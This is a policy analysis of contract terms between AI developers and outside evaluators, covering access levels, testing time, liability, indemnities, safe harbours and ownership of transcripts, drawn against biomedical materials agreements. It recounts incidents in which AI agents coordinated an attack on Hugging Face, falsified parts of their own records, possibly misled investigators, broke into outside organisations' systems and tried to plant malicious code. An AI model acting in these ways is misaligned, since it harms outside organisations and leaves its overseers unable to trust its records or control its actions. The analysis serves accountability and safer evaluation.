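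| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A nearly complete record, from which they could work out who had coordinated what |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much the search had missed, the investigators checked 100 random messages from the agents' message board. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

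The researchers had already sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data on 3 August, and had offered to continue without that data if the report could describe the gap. OpenAI chose to have them continue without it because collecting everything would take too long. After the check, OpenAI supplied most of the data they wanted. In the final set, the researchers could trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them.

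The extra data corrected mistakes. Until the third visit, the investigators thought a word that appeared repeatedly in the messages was the name of a project phase. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed much of the work. They also learned only then that some agents had successfully falsified small parts of their own records. If the work had stopped after two days, as planned, the published report would have contained neither finding.

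Working on the premises also made the report harder to check. The investigators wrote much of it elsewhere, where they could not consult the transcripts. They describe one agent that seemed about to risk its own task for the others, but they could not tell from their notes whether it did, and by then they had left the building. OpenAI understandably wants to keep raw transcripts on its own machines. A right to return and check specific passages during drafting would have allowed that and probably made several of the report's footnotes unnecessary.

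The shortage of time also forced the investigators to rely on AI. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that this could weaken the investigation. Without AI, they could not have got through the material in anything close to six days.

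### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics objected more to the word "independent" in the report's title than to its findings. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* announced the report on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter there argued that no other industry would use the word for a report that the company could redact. The commenter also pointed out that future access, free credits and the next invitation all depended on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates American plane crashes, and a law requiring it if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

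Another commenter thought the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they saw that some of the agents' coordination began outside the data they had. Someone replied that the root causes were out of scope, which is true but doesn't answer the complaint, which was about the scope itself.

In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that investigations into how a model behaved, rather than how managers designed and ran the system, risk "building the company's defense for it". The seven questions fit that description because they all concern the agents or the test, not decisions by OpenAI's management. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries into the incident and may ask about those decisions.

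The investigators list the excluded topics near the beginning of their report. They state on the first page that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and do not vouch for it. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

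Platformer also argues in OpenAI's favour that the company had no obligation to give outsiders access. Refusing the terms would have left the public with only OpenAI's account, which the company prepared with help from advisers it had engaged, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

Both sides have a point, because independence can apply to the analysis or to the choice of what to analyse. The investigators seem to have reached their own conclusions from the data, and they successfully pushed for more of it, but OpenAI had the final say over the questions, dates and records. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but almost none of whether OpenAI should have stopped them. The critics' case is strongest on the later visits. The investigators got the most valuable data because OpenAI chose to invite them, and a less willing company could have ended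 the work on 31 July. An agreement could prevent this by giving evaluators a right to more time and data whenever they can show that what they received is seriously incomplete.

### How long evaluators have a model before release

Evaluators who test a new model before launch can have even less time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. In the cases they reviewed, access before release ranged from none to more than 20 business days. They describe the typical period as days rather than weeks.

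Some access periods are longer. OpenAI's outside testers had several months with snapshots of GPT-4o, and assessors had several weeks to review the company's experiments on gpt-oss. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic does not have to follow a launch date.

These figures are hard to compare. Five days of testing could involve one person or ten, and could start with the final version or with an early snapshot that the developer later replaced. The figures come from evaluation reports that developers and evaluators chose to release, so tests without a public report are missing. They also don't show whether a contract set the limit or the developer finished the model only a few days before its launch. That difference matters when drafting an agreement, because a clause promising four weeks achieves little if the developer can keep changing the model during the fourth.

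With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty ones and rerun those that gave surprising results. This reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. But longer access takes up the developer's staff time and can interfere with the release schedule.

Developers also cap how much an evaluator can send to a model per minute, and a low cap can make even a long test period nearly useless. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI raised the cap from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million. At the full rate, the investigators could process as many tokens in one day of the last visit as in ten days of the first.

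### Three proposed levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who choose to sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. Appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might be suitable |
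|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | "Best practice" | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | "The state of the art" | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

AL1 is worth having because an evaluator that can only ask questions may still find dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards, especially if it gets a version that does not refuse requests. But it can't treat a clean result as strong evidence of safety. Without the model's written reasoning, it may be unable to tell a model that lacks a skill from one that is declining to use it. With minimal information, it can't check whether the developer ran its own safety tests on the version the public will get.

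Limits on questions also make rare behaviour easy to miss. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the evaluator can ask 2,000 times a day. After four days and 8,000 attempts, the evaluator has about a 55% chance of having seen the answer. After 20 days the chance is 98%. An evaluator with grey-box access to the probability of each possible next word could calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. Deeper access can therefore make up for a short test, but the calculation works only for an answer the evaluator has thought of in advance. It helps much less with an agent that goes wrong after hours of work.

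Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to a rival, but they also have other reasons to limit access. For example, the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its size and design. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and interfaces that allow deeper tests without handing over the weights. Some of the more advanced technical tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use.

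Calling the lowest level "best practice" seems generous to developers. That level reflects what evaluators commonly receive now, and the paper accepts that the standards may rise. Until they do, a company could offer a question-and-answer interface and very little information, and call that best practice.

The levels also combine the ability to query a model with access to information about it, though an evaluator can have one without the other. The Hugging Face investigators could not query the main model, which puts them below AL1, yet they read its raw reasoning in over a thousand transcripts and questioned the staff who were studying it. An agreement that promised them "AL1 access" would have described neither the restriction on queries nor the access to transcripts and staff. The category names are also used inconsistently. Hurel and colleagues count training the model further on an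 evaluator's own data as grey-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count it as white-box. If an evaluator's tests depend on that kind of training, the contract should name it, along with the versions, records, usage caps and dates.

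## Liability, indemnity and the risk of being sued

An evaluator can get good terms on access, time and publication and still go bankrupt if a test goes wrong. Suppose it is measuring how well an unreleased model can hack. Three kinds of trouble could follow:

- The model gets out of the test network and damages a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues.
- Thieves steal the evaluator's transcripts, a rival company learns from them how the model works, and the developer wants compensation.
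- The evaluator publishes its results, and the developer sues it or closes its accounts.

An indemnity can settle who ultimately pays for the hospital's damage or the leak. A safe harbour limits how the developer can respond to the publication, but it doesn't bind the hospital. Developers have published almost nothing about liability in their access agreements, so biomedical contracts are again a useful starting point.

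### The liability clause for laboratory materials

The UBMTA, the standard contract for sharing laboratory materials, deals with liability in two short paragraphs. In NIH's text, the provider warns that the material is experimental and "may have hazardous properties", and gives no warranty of any kind, including any promise that using the material won't infringe a patent. As far as the law allows, the recipient "assumes all liability for damages" from using, storing or disposing of the material. The provider is not liable to the recipient for such losses unless its gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused them. Both paragraphs stay in force after the agreement ends.

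Gross negligence means an extreme lack of care, beyond an ordinary mistake. Suppose a university sends out a cell line contaminated with a virus, and a technician at the receiving laboratory falls ill. The recipient would probably bear the cost if the sender had forgotten a routine check, but the exception would probably apply if the sender knew about the virus and kept quiet.

This clause is milder than an indemnity, because the recipient does not expressly promise to defend the provider in court or repay its losses. By contrast, when Florida State University sends material to a company, its form requires the company to "defend, indemnify and hold" the university harmless, except where the university's own negligence or wrongdoing directly caused the loss. Many universities cannot make the same promise in return.

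### Why many public universities cannot sign an indemnity

According to the University of Texas System's *Explanation of Indemnification Limitations and Insurance*, nobody can sue the state of Texas without its legislature's consent, and the state constitution forbids gifts of public money without express authority. A public university that paid another organisation's legal bill would be making such a gift. State law lets people sue over some injuries that university employees negligently cause, but it caps the payment at $250,000 per person and $500,000 per incident, or $100,000 for property damage. The state usually doesn't buy general liability insurance for its employees' mistakes.

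The Texas exception covers harm from vehicles, motor-driven equipment and the condition or use of physical property, so it may not help a business whose files an AI model deletes during a university's test.

Other states have similar rules. Kentucky law does not let the University of Louisville indemnify anyone. According to Iowa State University's *Alternate Indemnification Clauses*, any clause that makes the university responsible for the other side's wrongful conduct is unconstitutional in Iowa. Some private universities also refuse to give indemnities. Carnegie Mellon University's *Indemnification* rules out mutual indemnities with companies, because a lawsuit over a company's use of research results could put the university's endowment at risk.

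Negotiators usually get around the problem by making each side responsible for its own conduct, one of the alternatives Iowa State offers. The University of Texas System keeps the word "indemnify" but limits the obligation. Under its *Review of Indemnification Clauses*, a university indemnifies a sponsor only for negligence and only "to the extent authorized under the Constitution and laws" of Texas. The sponsor may therefore be able to recover no more than the state's caps allow.

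Lawyers also have to watch for indemnities that don't use the word "indemnify". Weber State University's *Indemnification/Governmental Immunity* warns staff that the phrases "is responsible for" and "will reimburse" may create an indemnity. Iowa State's alternatives use similar language but are safe because the university takes responsibility only for its own people.

A developer that puts an indemnity in its standard access agreement and refuses to change it excludes many public universities, intentionally or not, because they can't legally sign. The remaining evaluators would be private organisations, some of which can't afford to sign.

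### What an uncapped indemnity costs a small evaluator

Suppose a developer requires evaluators to repay any loss from a leak, with no upper limit, and each project has a 1-in-200 chance of a leak that costs the developer $20 million. The average cost is then $100,000 a project. The table compares a small non-profit with a large contractor.

| | Non-profit | Contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | $3 million | $300 million |
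| Payment after a leak, with no cap | $3 million, and it closes | $20 million, about 7% of its reserves |
| Payment after a leak, with a $1 million cap | $1 million, a third of its reserves | $1 million, 0.3% of its reserves |

The contractor can add $100,000 to its price for each project, but a non-profit that takes no payment from developers cannot. If it does ten projects a year, it has about a 5% chance of closing in any one year and a 22% chance over five years. Its board could reasonably refuse the contract even if it thought each project was very safe.

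The developer also gains less from the uncapped clause than it might expect, because a non-profit with $3 million cannot pay $20 million. The $1 million cap therefore reduces what the developer could collect by at most $2 million. Paying $1 million would still take a third of the non-profit's reserves, which gives it a strong reason to store transcripts carefully.

Commercial contracts often exempt breaches of confidentiality from their liability caps, so an evaluator has to check that the cap covers leaks. A stolen key to an unreleased model could cause far more damage than METR's lost key to a public model.

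### Promises not to sue researchers

Researchers who test public AI products without an invitation face a different legal risk, because the terms of service often forbid such testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, and they found an appeals process at only three of the seven companies.

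Some companies already had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security flaws such as unauthorised access to accounts, and did not cover research into whether a model would produce hate speech or ignore its safeguards. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. That made their promises much weaker, since a company could decide that a researcher did not qualify after seeing an embarrassing result.

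Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its policy on disclosing flaws, would treat their access as authorised under American hacking law, and would waive any terms of service that conflicted with the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. The paper's summary refers to "indemnifying" safety research, but its model wording for the legal safe harbour contains no promise to pay. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would only make known that the research was in good faith. The proposal also leaves out criminal liability, which a company cannot waive.

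After seeing an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety, but the researchers still found the scope ambiguous. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

In January 2026 the security company HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters promise to treat good-faith research as authorised, not to take legal action over it, and to support researchers if third parties make claims. The announcement lists Anthropic among HackerOne's customers but does not name any developer that has adopted the terms.

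Anthropic's policy was narrower at that time. It defined good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a vulnerability to report, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A researcher who measures how often a model gives dangerous advice might not meet that definition. OpenAI pays for reports of some safety problems, but its general programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It invites selected researchers to look for jailbreaks in private programmes. Its programme for biological risks covers only GPT-5.6 and requires participants to sign an NDA.

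Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers that sign the safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) helped to draft, promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing findings, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions. But this promise applies to models already on the market.

Longpre and colleagues likewise limited their proposal to released models. HackerOne's terms cover any AI system that the adopter owns or controls, which could include an unreleased one, but do not give anyone the right to use it. An evaluator of an unreleased model therefore needs the promise written into its access agreement.

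The agreement already authorises the evaluator to use the model, so an evaluator who stays within the agreed scope is unlikely to face a hacking claim. A claim for breach of the confidentiality or publication clause is more likely. A useful safe harbour would rule out legal action over a report that had gone through the agreed review, and would stop the developer from cutting off access because it disliked the findings. Some statutes also protect certain disclosures regardless of the contract's terms.

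### Tests that reached real systems

None of these promises would have helped much in the summer of 2026, when the people at risk were outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs. The search found three break-ins, each at a different outside organisation, of the four that METR later agreed to investigate. In the most serious one, the model obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic could at first contact only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

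The tests used an environment belonging to Irregular, one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. Anthropic had switched off the filters and monitoring it uses on public models. It told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. Neither company knew about the mistake until Anthropic's review.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

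| | Anthropic and Irregular | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Who switched off the safeguards | Anthropic | The institute, as a trusted partner of the developers |
| Who supplied the test environment | Irregular | The institute |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Known harm to outsiders | Unauthorised access to three organisations | None found |

Under the UBMTA's rule, Irregular would bear its own losses from the incidents, and the institute any losses from its tests. To recover anything from Anthropic, Irregular would have to show gross negligence, and a misunderstanding that both companies missed looks more like an ordinary mistake. That seems harsh on Irregular, given that Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The institute has a weaker case for help, because it chose to allow internet access and to test without the filters,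 and says its monitoring was not designed to catch such behaviour in real time.

### What an injured outsider could claim

A contract between a developer and an evaluator settles how they divide the cost of a lawsuit from an outsider, but it doesn't stop the outsider from suing either of them. The law on such claims is still unsettled, and *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned about this uncertainty.

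Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule probably applies to evaluators too, because they use the models they test. Defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault, so the developer and the evaluator have good reason to blame each other.

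The first lawsuits target only the developer. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that a legal non-profit relied on the California rule when it sued OpenAI in September. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California filed its own suit in November, which it still has to prove. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

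Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports legal experts' view that negligence claims would focus on the company that "created, tested or deployed" the agent, and that more incidents would make the next one easier to call foreseeable. If courts accept this reasoning, it could count against evaluators too, because one that runs a similar test in 2027 can hardly claim that an escape was unforeseeable.

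### Who should bear the loss

Suppose a model escapes during a test and costs a hospital $2 million. A court finds the developer 60% at fault, for supplying a version without safeguards and not monitoring it, and the evaluator 40% at fault, for leaving a connection open. If each side is liable only for its own conduct, the evaluator pays $800,000. If the evaluator has signed a full indemnity, it pays the whole $2 million, including $1.2 million for the developer's mistakes.

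There are good reasons for the developer to carry most of this risk. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can watch the model and stop it, whereas a laboratory that sends out mice cannot see whether the recipient locks the cages. The developer also learns about its product from the test and usually has far more money than the evaluator. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for applying the legal rule for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Under that rule, whoever carries on the activity pays for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable care.

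An evaluator that never pays for an accident has less reason to prevent one, and the developer may not be able to inspect the evaluator's network. Evaluators often ask for versions without safeguards, so removing them is not the developer's choice alone. A developer that had to pay for every evaluator's mistakes might also restrict access to a few large contractors.

Clinical-trial agreements suggest a compromise. Under the University of Texas System's guidance, the sponsor's indemnity depends partly on who wrote the protocol. If the university wrote it, the university may accept an indemnity that covers only each side's negligence, or none at all. Evaluators mostly design their own tests, so a developer could use this precedent to refuse an indemnity. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a doctor who designs a trial normally receives the company's drug in its intended form, while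 an evaluator may receive a model with its main protections removed.

A fair clause would therefore make the developer pay for harm the model does to outsiders, as long as the evaluator has followed agreed safety conditions. If the evaluator's breach of those conditions contributed to the harm, the evaluator would pay its share, up to a cap it could insure. The cap would not apply to deliberate misconduct. The contract must state the conditions precisely for this to work, and Anthropic has since published a set that could serve as a starting point.

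### The conditions Anthropic set for its partners

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models after the incidents and resumed them under new conditions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests such models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to them:

- Run the tests in an isolated environment, with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
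- Check beforehand, under close human supervision, whether the model can escape, and confirm that the task is solvable.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions rather than as claims about its surroundings.
- Monitor the model continuously, and stop the run and alert a person if it goes out of scope.

These conditions address what went wrong. A check before each evaluation might have revealed the open connection at Irregular, and continuous monitoring might have stopped the agents at the AI Security Institute sooner. Anthropic says it follows the same practices internally.

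Anthropic does not say who pays if an accident happens anyway. After the July incidents, it wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", but that was not an offer to cover anyone's losses. The conditions could increase an evaluator's liability, because a court may treat an agreed safety practice as the standard of reasonable care. An evaluator that skipped one check would then have trouble defending itself, even if Anthropic had also made mistakes. If Anthropic promised to pay for harm when a partner had met every condition, partners would get some protection in return for the extra work.

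Continuous monitoring will be hardest for small evaluators. It requires staff who can respond when a test runs overnight, and a non-profit with a dozen employees may not have them. Anthropic could provide the monitoring, since it already runs a similar system on its internal tests, but it would then see the evaluator's methods and results as they emerged.

When a test needs internet access to be realistic, Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope. If Anthropic has approved the connection and a model still gets into a stranger's computer, it will find it hard to argue that the evaluator alone should pay.

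## Ownership and reuse of models, transcripts, tests and results

When a test ends, the developer usually has a log of every question the evaluator sent. The evaluator has scores, perhaps transcripts, and sometimes a version of the model that it trained further. Each side may want to reuse what it holds, or to stop the other from doing so. The UBMTA dealt with a similar problem for cell lines and mice, so its categories are a useful starting point.

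### How the UBMTA divides the property

The provider owns the "material", which in NIH's text includes the original sample, its progeny and its unmodified derivatives. Progeny are unmodified descendants, such as the cells that grow from a cell. Unmodified derivatives are functional parts of the sample or products that the sample makes. For example, if one university sends another a cell line that secretes an antibody, the first university owns the original cells, all the cells that grow from them, and the antibody.

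A modification is anything the recipient creates that contains the material. If the recipient crosses the provider's mouse with a strain of its own, the recipient owns the new strain, but the provider still owns the part that came from the provider's mouse. The recipient may pass the new strain to non-profit institutions for research and teaching, on terms that protect the provider equally well. It needs the provider's written consent to supply the strain to a company.

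The recipient owns anything else it creates by using the material, and may distribute it freely. If it uses the mice to discover a drug that contains nothing from them, the provider gets no share of the profits. To claim a share, a provider would need a reach-through right, and NIH states that the UBMTA doesn't grant one. NIH had listed demands for rights in recipients' inventions among the problems that delayed sharing.

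NIH found it harder to get companies to give up such claims. Its working group also drafted a version for companies supplying non-profits, which gave the company an option to negotiate a licence to any invention made with its material. This is milder than an automatic share, but the inventor still has to deal with the supplier before offering the invention freely to others.

### The same categories in an AI test

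The table applies the UBMTA's categories to a test of an unreleased model.

| Item | Closest UBMTA category | Owner on that comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The model and exact copies of it | Original material and progeny | Developer |
| The model's answers | Unmodified derivative, or research data, which the UBMTA does not assign to anyone | Unclear |
| A version that the evaluator trained further | Modification | Evaluator, except for the developer's model inside it |
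| Scores and analysis | Something the recipient creates that contains no material | Evaluator |
| Test questions written before access began | None | Evaluator |

Under the UBMTA's approach, the evaluator would own its analysis from the start, so it wouldn't need the licence that some of OpenAI's contracts grant back to evaluators.

The model's answers are the hardest item to classify. They resemble the antibody in that the model produces them, which would make them the developer's property. But they are also data about the model, like the blood-sugar readings a scientist takes from a mouse. American copyright protects only works with a human author, so an answer that a model wrote may be nobody's property. The developer's control over it would then depend on the contract and on who holds the logs.

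The comparison with blood-sugar readings fits most tests better. A reader can learn something about the model from a hundred answers about cyberattacks but can't reproduce it from them. With several million answers, however, a competitor could distil a cheaper imitation, whereas nobody can regrow cells from the antibody they secreted. A contract could therefore let the evaluator own its transcripts but forbid it to train an imitation on them.

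Owning a modification is also worth less in AI than in mouse breeding. A scientist who breeds a new strain keeps the mice in the laboratory, whereas an evaluator that trains a model through an API normally gets a version it can query but not copy, and the developer can delete that version the next day. Instead of ownership, the evaluator needs a promise that the developer will keep the version until, say, six months after publication. The contract should also state whether the developer may use the modified version. For example, if an evaluator trained a model to hide its aims to test detection methods, the developer might reasonably want to try its own methods on the same version.

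Under the UBMTA, the provider agrees to make the material available, as far as supplies allow, to other scientists who want to replicate the recipient's research, at least those at non-profit organisations, if they pay the costs. No AI developer is publicly known to have made an equivalent promise. Doing so would be expensive, since the developer would have to keep an old checkpoint working and give access to people it had not chosen.

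### What happened when DuPont gave up its claims

The best evidence on reach-through rights comes from the licensing of genetically engineered mice. In the 1980s, Harvard scientists partly funded by the chemical company DuPont bred the Oncomouse, which is prone to cancer. DuPont's own researchers developed Cre-lox, a tool that turns off a gene in a particular tissue. DuPont controlled the patents on both and offered academics a licence that required annual reports on their experiments, restricted informal exchanges of mice, and gave DuPont revenue from any commercial product that resulted.

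Very few universities signed. Some scientists exchanged mice anyway and risked a lawsuit. Engineering a mouse from scratch took at least 18 months and might still have infringed DuPont's patents.

NIH negotiated agreements with DuPont that removed most of these terms, for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Onco mice a year later. Academics got a free licence with no reach-through rights and could order the mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit that breeds research mice. According to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), they had to fill in a one-page form and pay a small fee for the mouse.

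*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) measured what scientists did next by counting citations. Scientists normally announce each new engineered mouse in a paper, and those who use the mouse usually cite that paper, so citations are a rough record of use. The study counted citations up to 2006 for 2,171 such papers published between 1987 and 1998. DuPont's terms had applied to 130 of the mice. The comparison group was 1,895 "knock-out" mice, in which scientists had deleted a gene, and 146 mice with natural mutations.

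Knock-out mice make a good comparison because the University of Utah never enforced its patent on the method, so scientists could use the mice on easy terms throughout. The researchers compared each paper's citations before and after the agreements, adjusting for the paper's age and the calendar year. If mouse research was growing generally, the comparison group would show the same growth.

Citations to the DuPont mice rose by 30% relative to the comparison group, after an adjustment period of about two years. The increase was 22% in the first three years after that period and 43% later. It came mainly from senior authors who had not cited a given mouse before, whose citations to it rose by 38%. Citations from senior authors who had already cited the mouse rose by 13%, which could easily be chance. The citing papers also used 26% more keywords that were new for that mouse, which suggests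 that scientists were asking new questions about it.

The two kinds of mice had started from different positions, and this helps to separate the effect of access from that of reach-through rights.

| | Cre-lox mice | Onco mice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | Very hard to obtain | Available from the Jackson Laboratory in defiance of DuPont's terms |
| Citations overall | Up 47% | Up 27% |
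| Citations in basic-research journals | Up 120% | No significant change |
| Citations in applied-research journals | No change | Up 57% |

Scientists could already get Onco mice, so the Onco agreement mostly removed the legal threat and DuPont's claim on products. Applied research grew, which makes sense because that was where DuPont would have claimed a share. The Cre-lox agreement also made Cre-lox mice much easier to get, and basic research grew instead. An AI evaluator would be like the Onco scientists before the agreement if it had good access to a model but the developer had a claim over its later inventions. It could still run tests, but might hesitate to build a monitoring tool from what it learned.

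The 120% figure is shaky because only 28 of the mice were Cre-lox mice. Citations don't measure the quality of the research. When the researchers allowed for a separate trend for the DuPont mice, the initial rise was only about 15%, though it then grew by about 5% a year, according to lecture slides by Aghion (2016), in *Économie de la science*. Some scientists may have switched to the DuPont mice from other mice, in which case total research grew by less than the study suggests. The agreements also changed the price, paperwork and supply at the same time, so even comparing the two kinds of mice can't isolate the effect of a single clause.

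The final version of the study, by Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. DuPont might have argued the opposite, that nobody would invent new mice without the prospect of a share in later products. The finding is less reassuring for AI, because academics made many of those mice with public money and had other reasons to continue. But an AI developer earns its money from selling the model, and is unlikely to build fewer models just because it can't claim an evaluator's inventions.

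### How often scientists refuse to share materials

DuPont was an unusually strict owner. *Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) gives a more typical picture, based on a late-2004 survey of 414 American biomedical researchers at universities, hospitals, government laboratories and non-profits. About three quarters had requested a research material in the previous two years. They reported that 18% of their requests to other academics and 33% of their requests to companies went unfulfilled.

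As suppliers, the same people said they had failed to fulfil only 6% of requests from academics. The true rate is probably in between, since scientists may not remember an unanswered email as a refusal. Unfulfilled requests to other academics caused about one abandoned project per ten researchers each year.

Patents caused much less trouble. Only 32 of the 381 researchers who answered the question believed they had used knowledge covered by someone else's patent. Five of them reported a delay of over a month, and none abandoned a line of research. One reason is that 95% of the researchers did not regularly check for patents. Researchers can easily ignore a patent, but they can't experiment on another scientist's mouse unless that scientist provides it.

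This seems to conflict with the DuPont study, but DuPont had both restricted the supply of mice and enforced its patents. A survey about delayed or abandoned projects also misses scientists who never considered using a mouse because of its terms, and the DuPont study found most of the growth among newcomers. Cohen and Walsh (2008) conclude in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research* that academics can exclude others more easily through secrecy or by not sharing materials than through patents.

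Contracts accounted for some of the delay. Suppliers asked for an MTA in 42% of cases, and about 11% of all requests led to negotiations of more than a month. Nine years after the UBMTA, 29% of the agreements that the researchers signed still contained some form of reach-through claim, and 26% restricted publication. These figures depend on scientists' memories of documents that their universities' lawyers had often negotiated.

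Drugs were the hardest materials to get. Only 44% of the academics who asked companies for drugs or potential drugs received everything they requested, compared with more than half for other materials. Suppliers were less willing to share if they had commercial interests or faced many scientific competitors. AI evaluators will probably face similar difficulties, because an unreleased model is more like an experimental drug than like other research materials, such as laboratory mice.

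### How a second evaluator could check the transcripts

A developer that won't let a second team rerun a test could still let that team read the first team's transcripts. Data use agreements are the best guide to terms for such sharing. Under NIH's well-known rules for human genetic data, for example, a scientist applies for specific records, a committee decides whether the project fits what the patients agreed to, and the scientist's institution then accepts limits on what the scientist may do.

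| Limit | Rule for genetic data | What would suit transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use the data only for the approved project | List "checking the published findings" as an approved purpose |
| Linkage | Do not combine the data with other information to work out who the patients are | Allow comparison with other models' transcripts, but not to copy the model |
| Re-identification | Do not try to identify or contact patients | Do not try to identify real people in the transcripts or extract the model's design |
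| Onward transfer | Share only with approved users; collaborators elsewhere must apply themselves | Let a second evaluator apply for the same transcripts under the same duties |

The rule on onward transfer is the most useful of these. It stops the first scientist from emailing the data to a friend, but gives the friend a legitimate way to get it. A plain ban on sharing, which is common in NDAs, gives the friend no such way. The purpose clause also needs care, because if a contract lets an evaluator use transcripts only "to evaluate the model", a lawyer could argue that reviewing someone else's evaluation is a different purpose.

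A second evaluator wouldn't need to see every transcript. Suppose the first evaluator read 1,000 transcripts and judged that the model had been deceptive in 120 of them. The second could read those 120 to look for false alarms, plus a random 100 of the other 880. If the first evaluator had overlooked 44 cases of deception, the random sample would have a better than 99% chance of including at least one. The second evaluator would see 220 transcripts instead of 1,000, so a leak would do less damage. The developer shouldn't choose the sample, because it could leave out transcripts that reflect badly on its model.

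A second evaluator who only reads the transcripts can check the first evaluator's judgement of what the model did. If the original questions had pushed the model towards deception, the second evaluator might suspect it but would have to run new questions to be sure.

NIH holds the genetic data and decides on applications for access, so the scientists who collected the data can't refuse a critic. If the developer holds the transcripts and decides who may see them, it can turn down anyone it expects to disagree. The contract could reduce this risk by naming two or three acceptable reviewers before the test begins, when neither side knows the results.

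### When the developer trains on the tests

Reuse can also harm the evaluator. If a developer trains its next model on an evaluator's questions, that model may get them right because it has memorised the answers.

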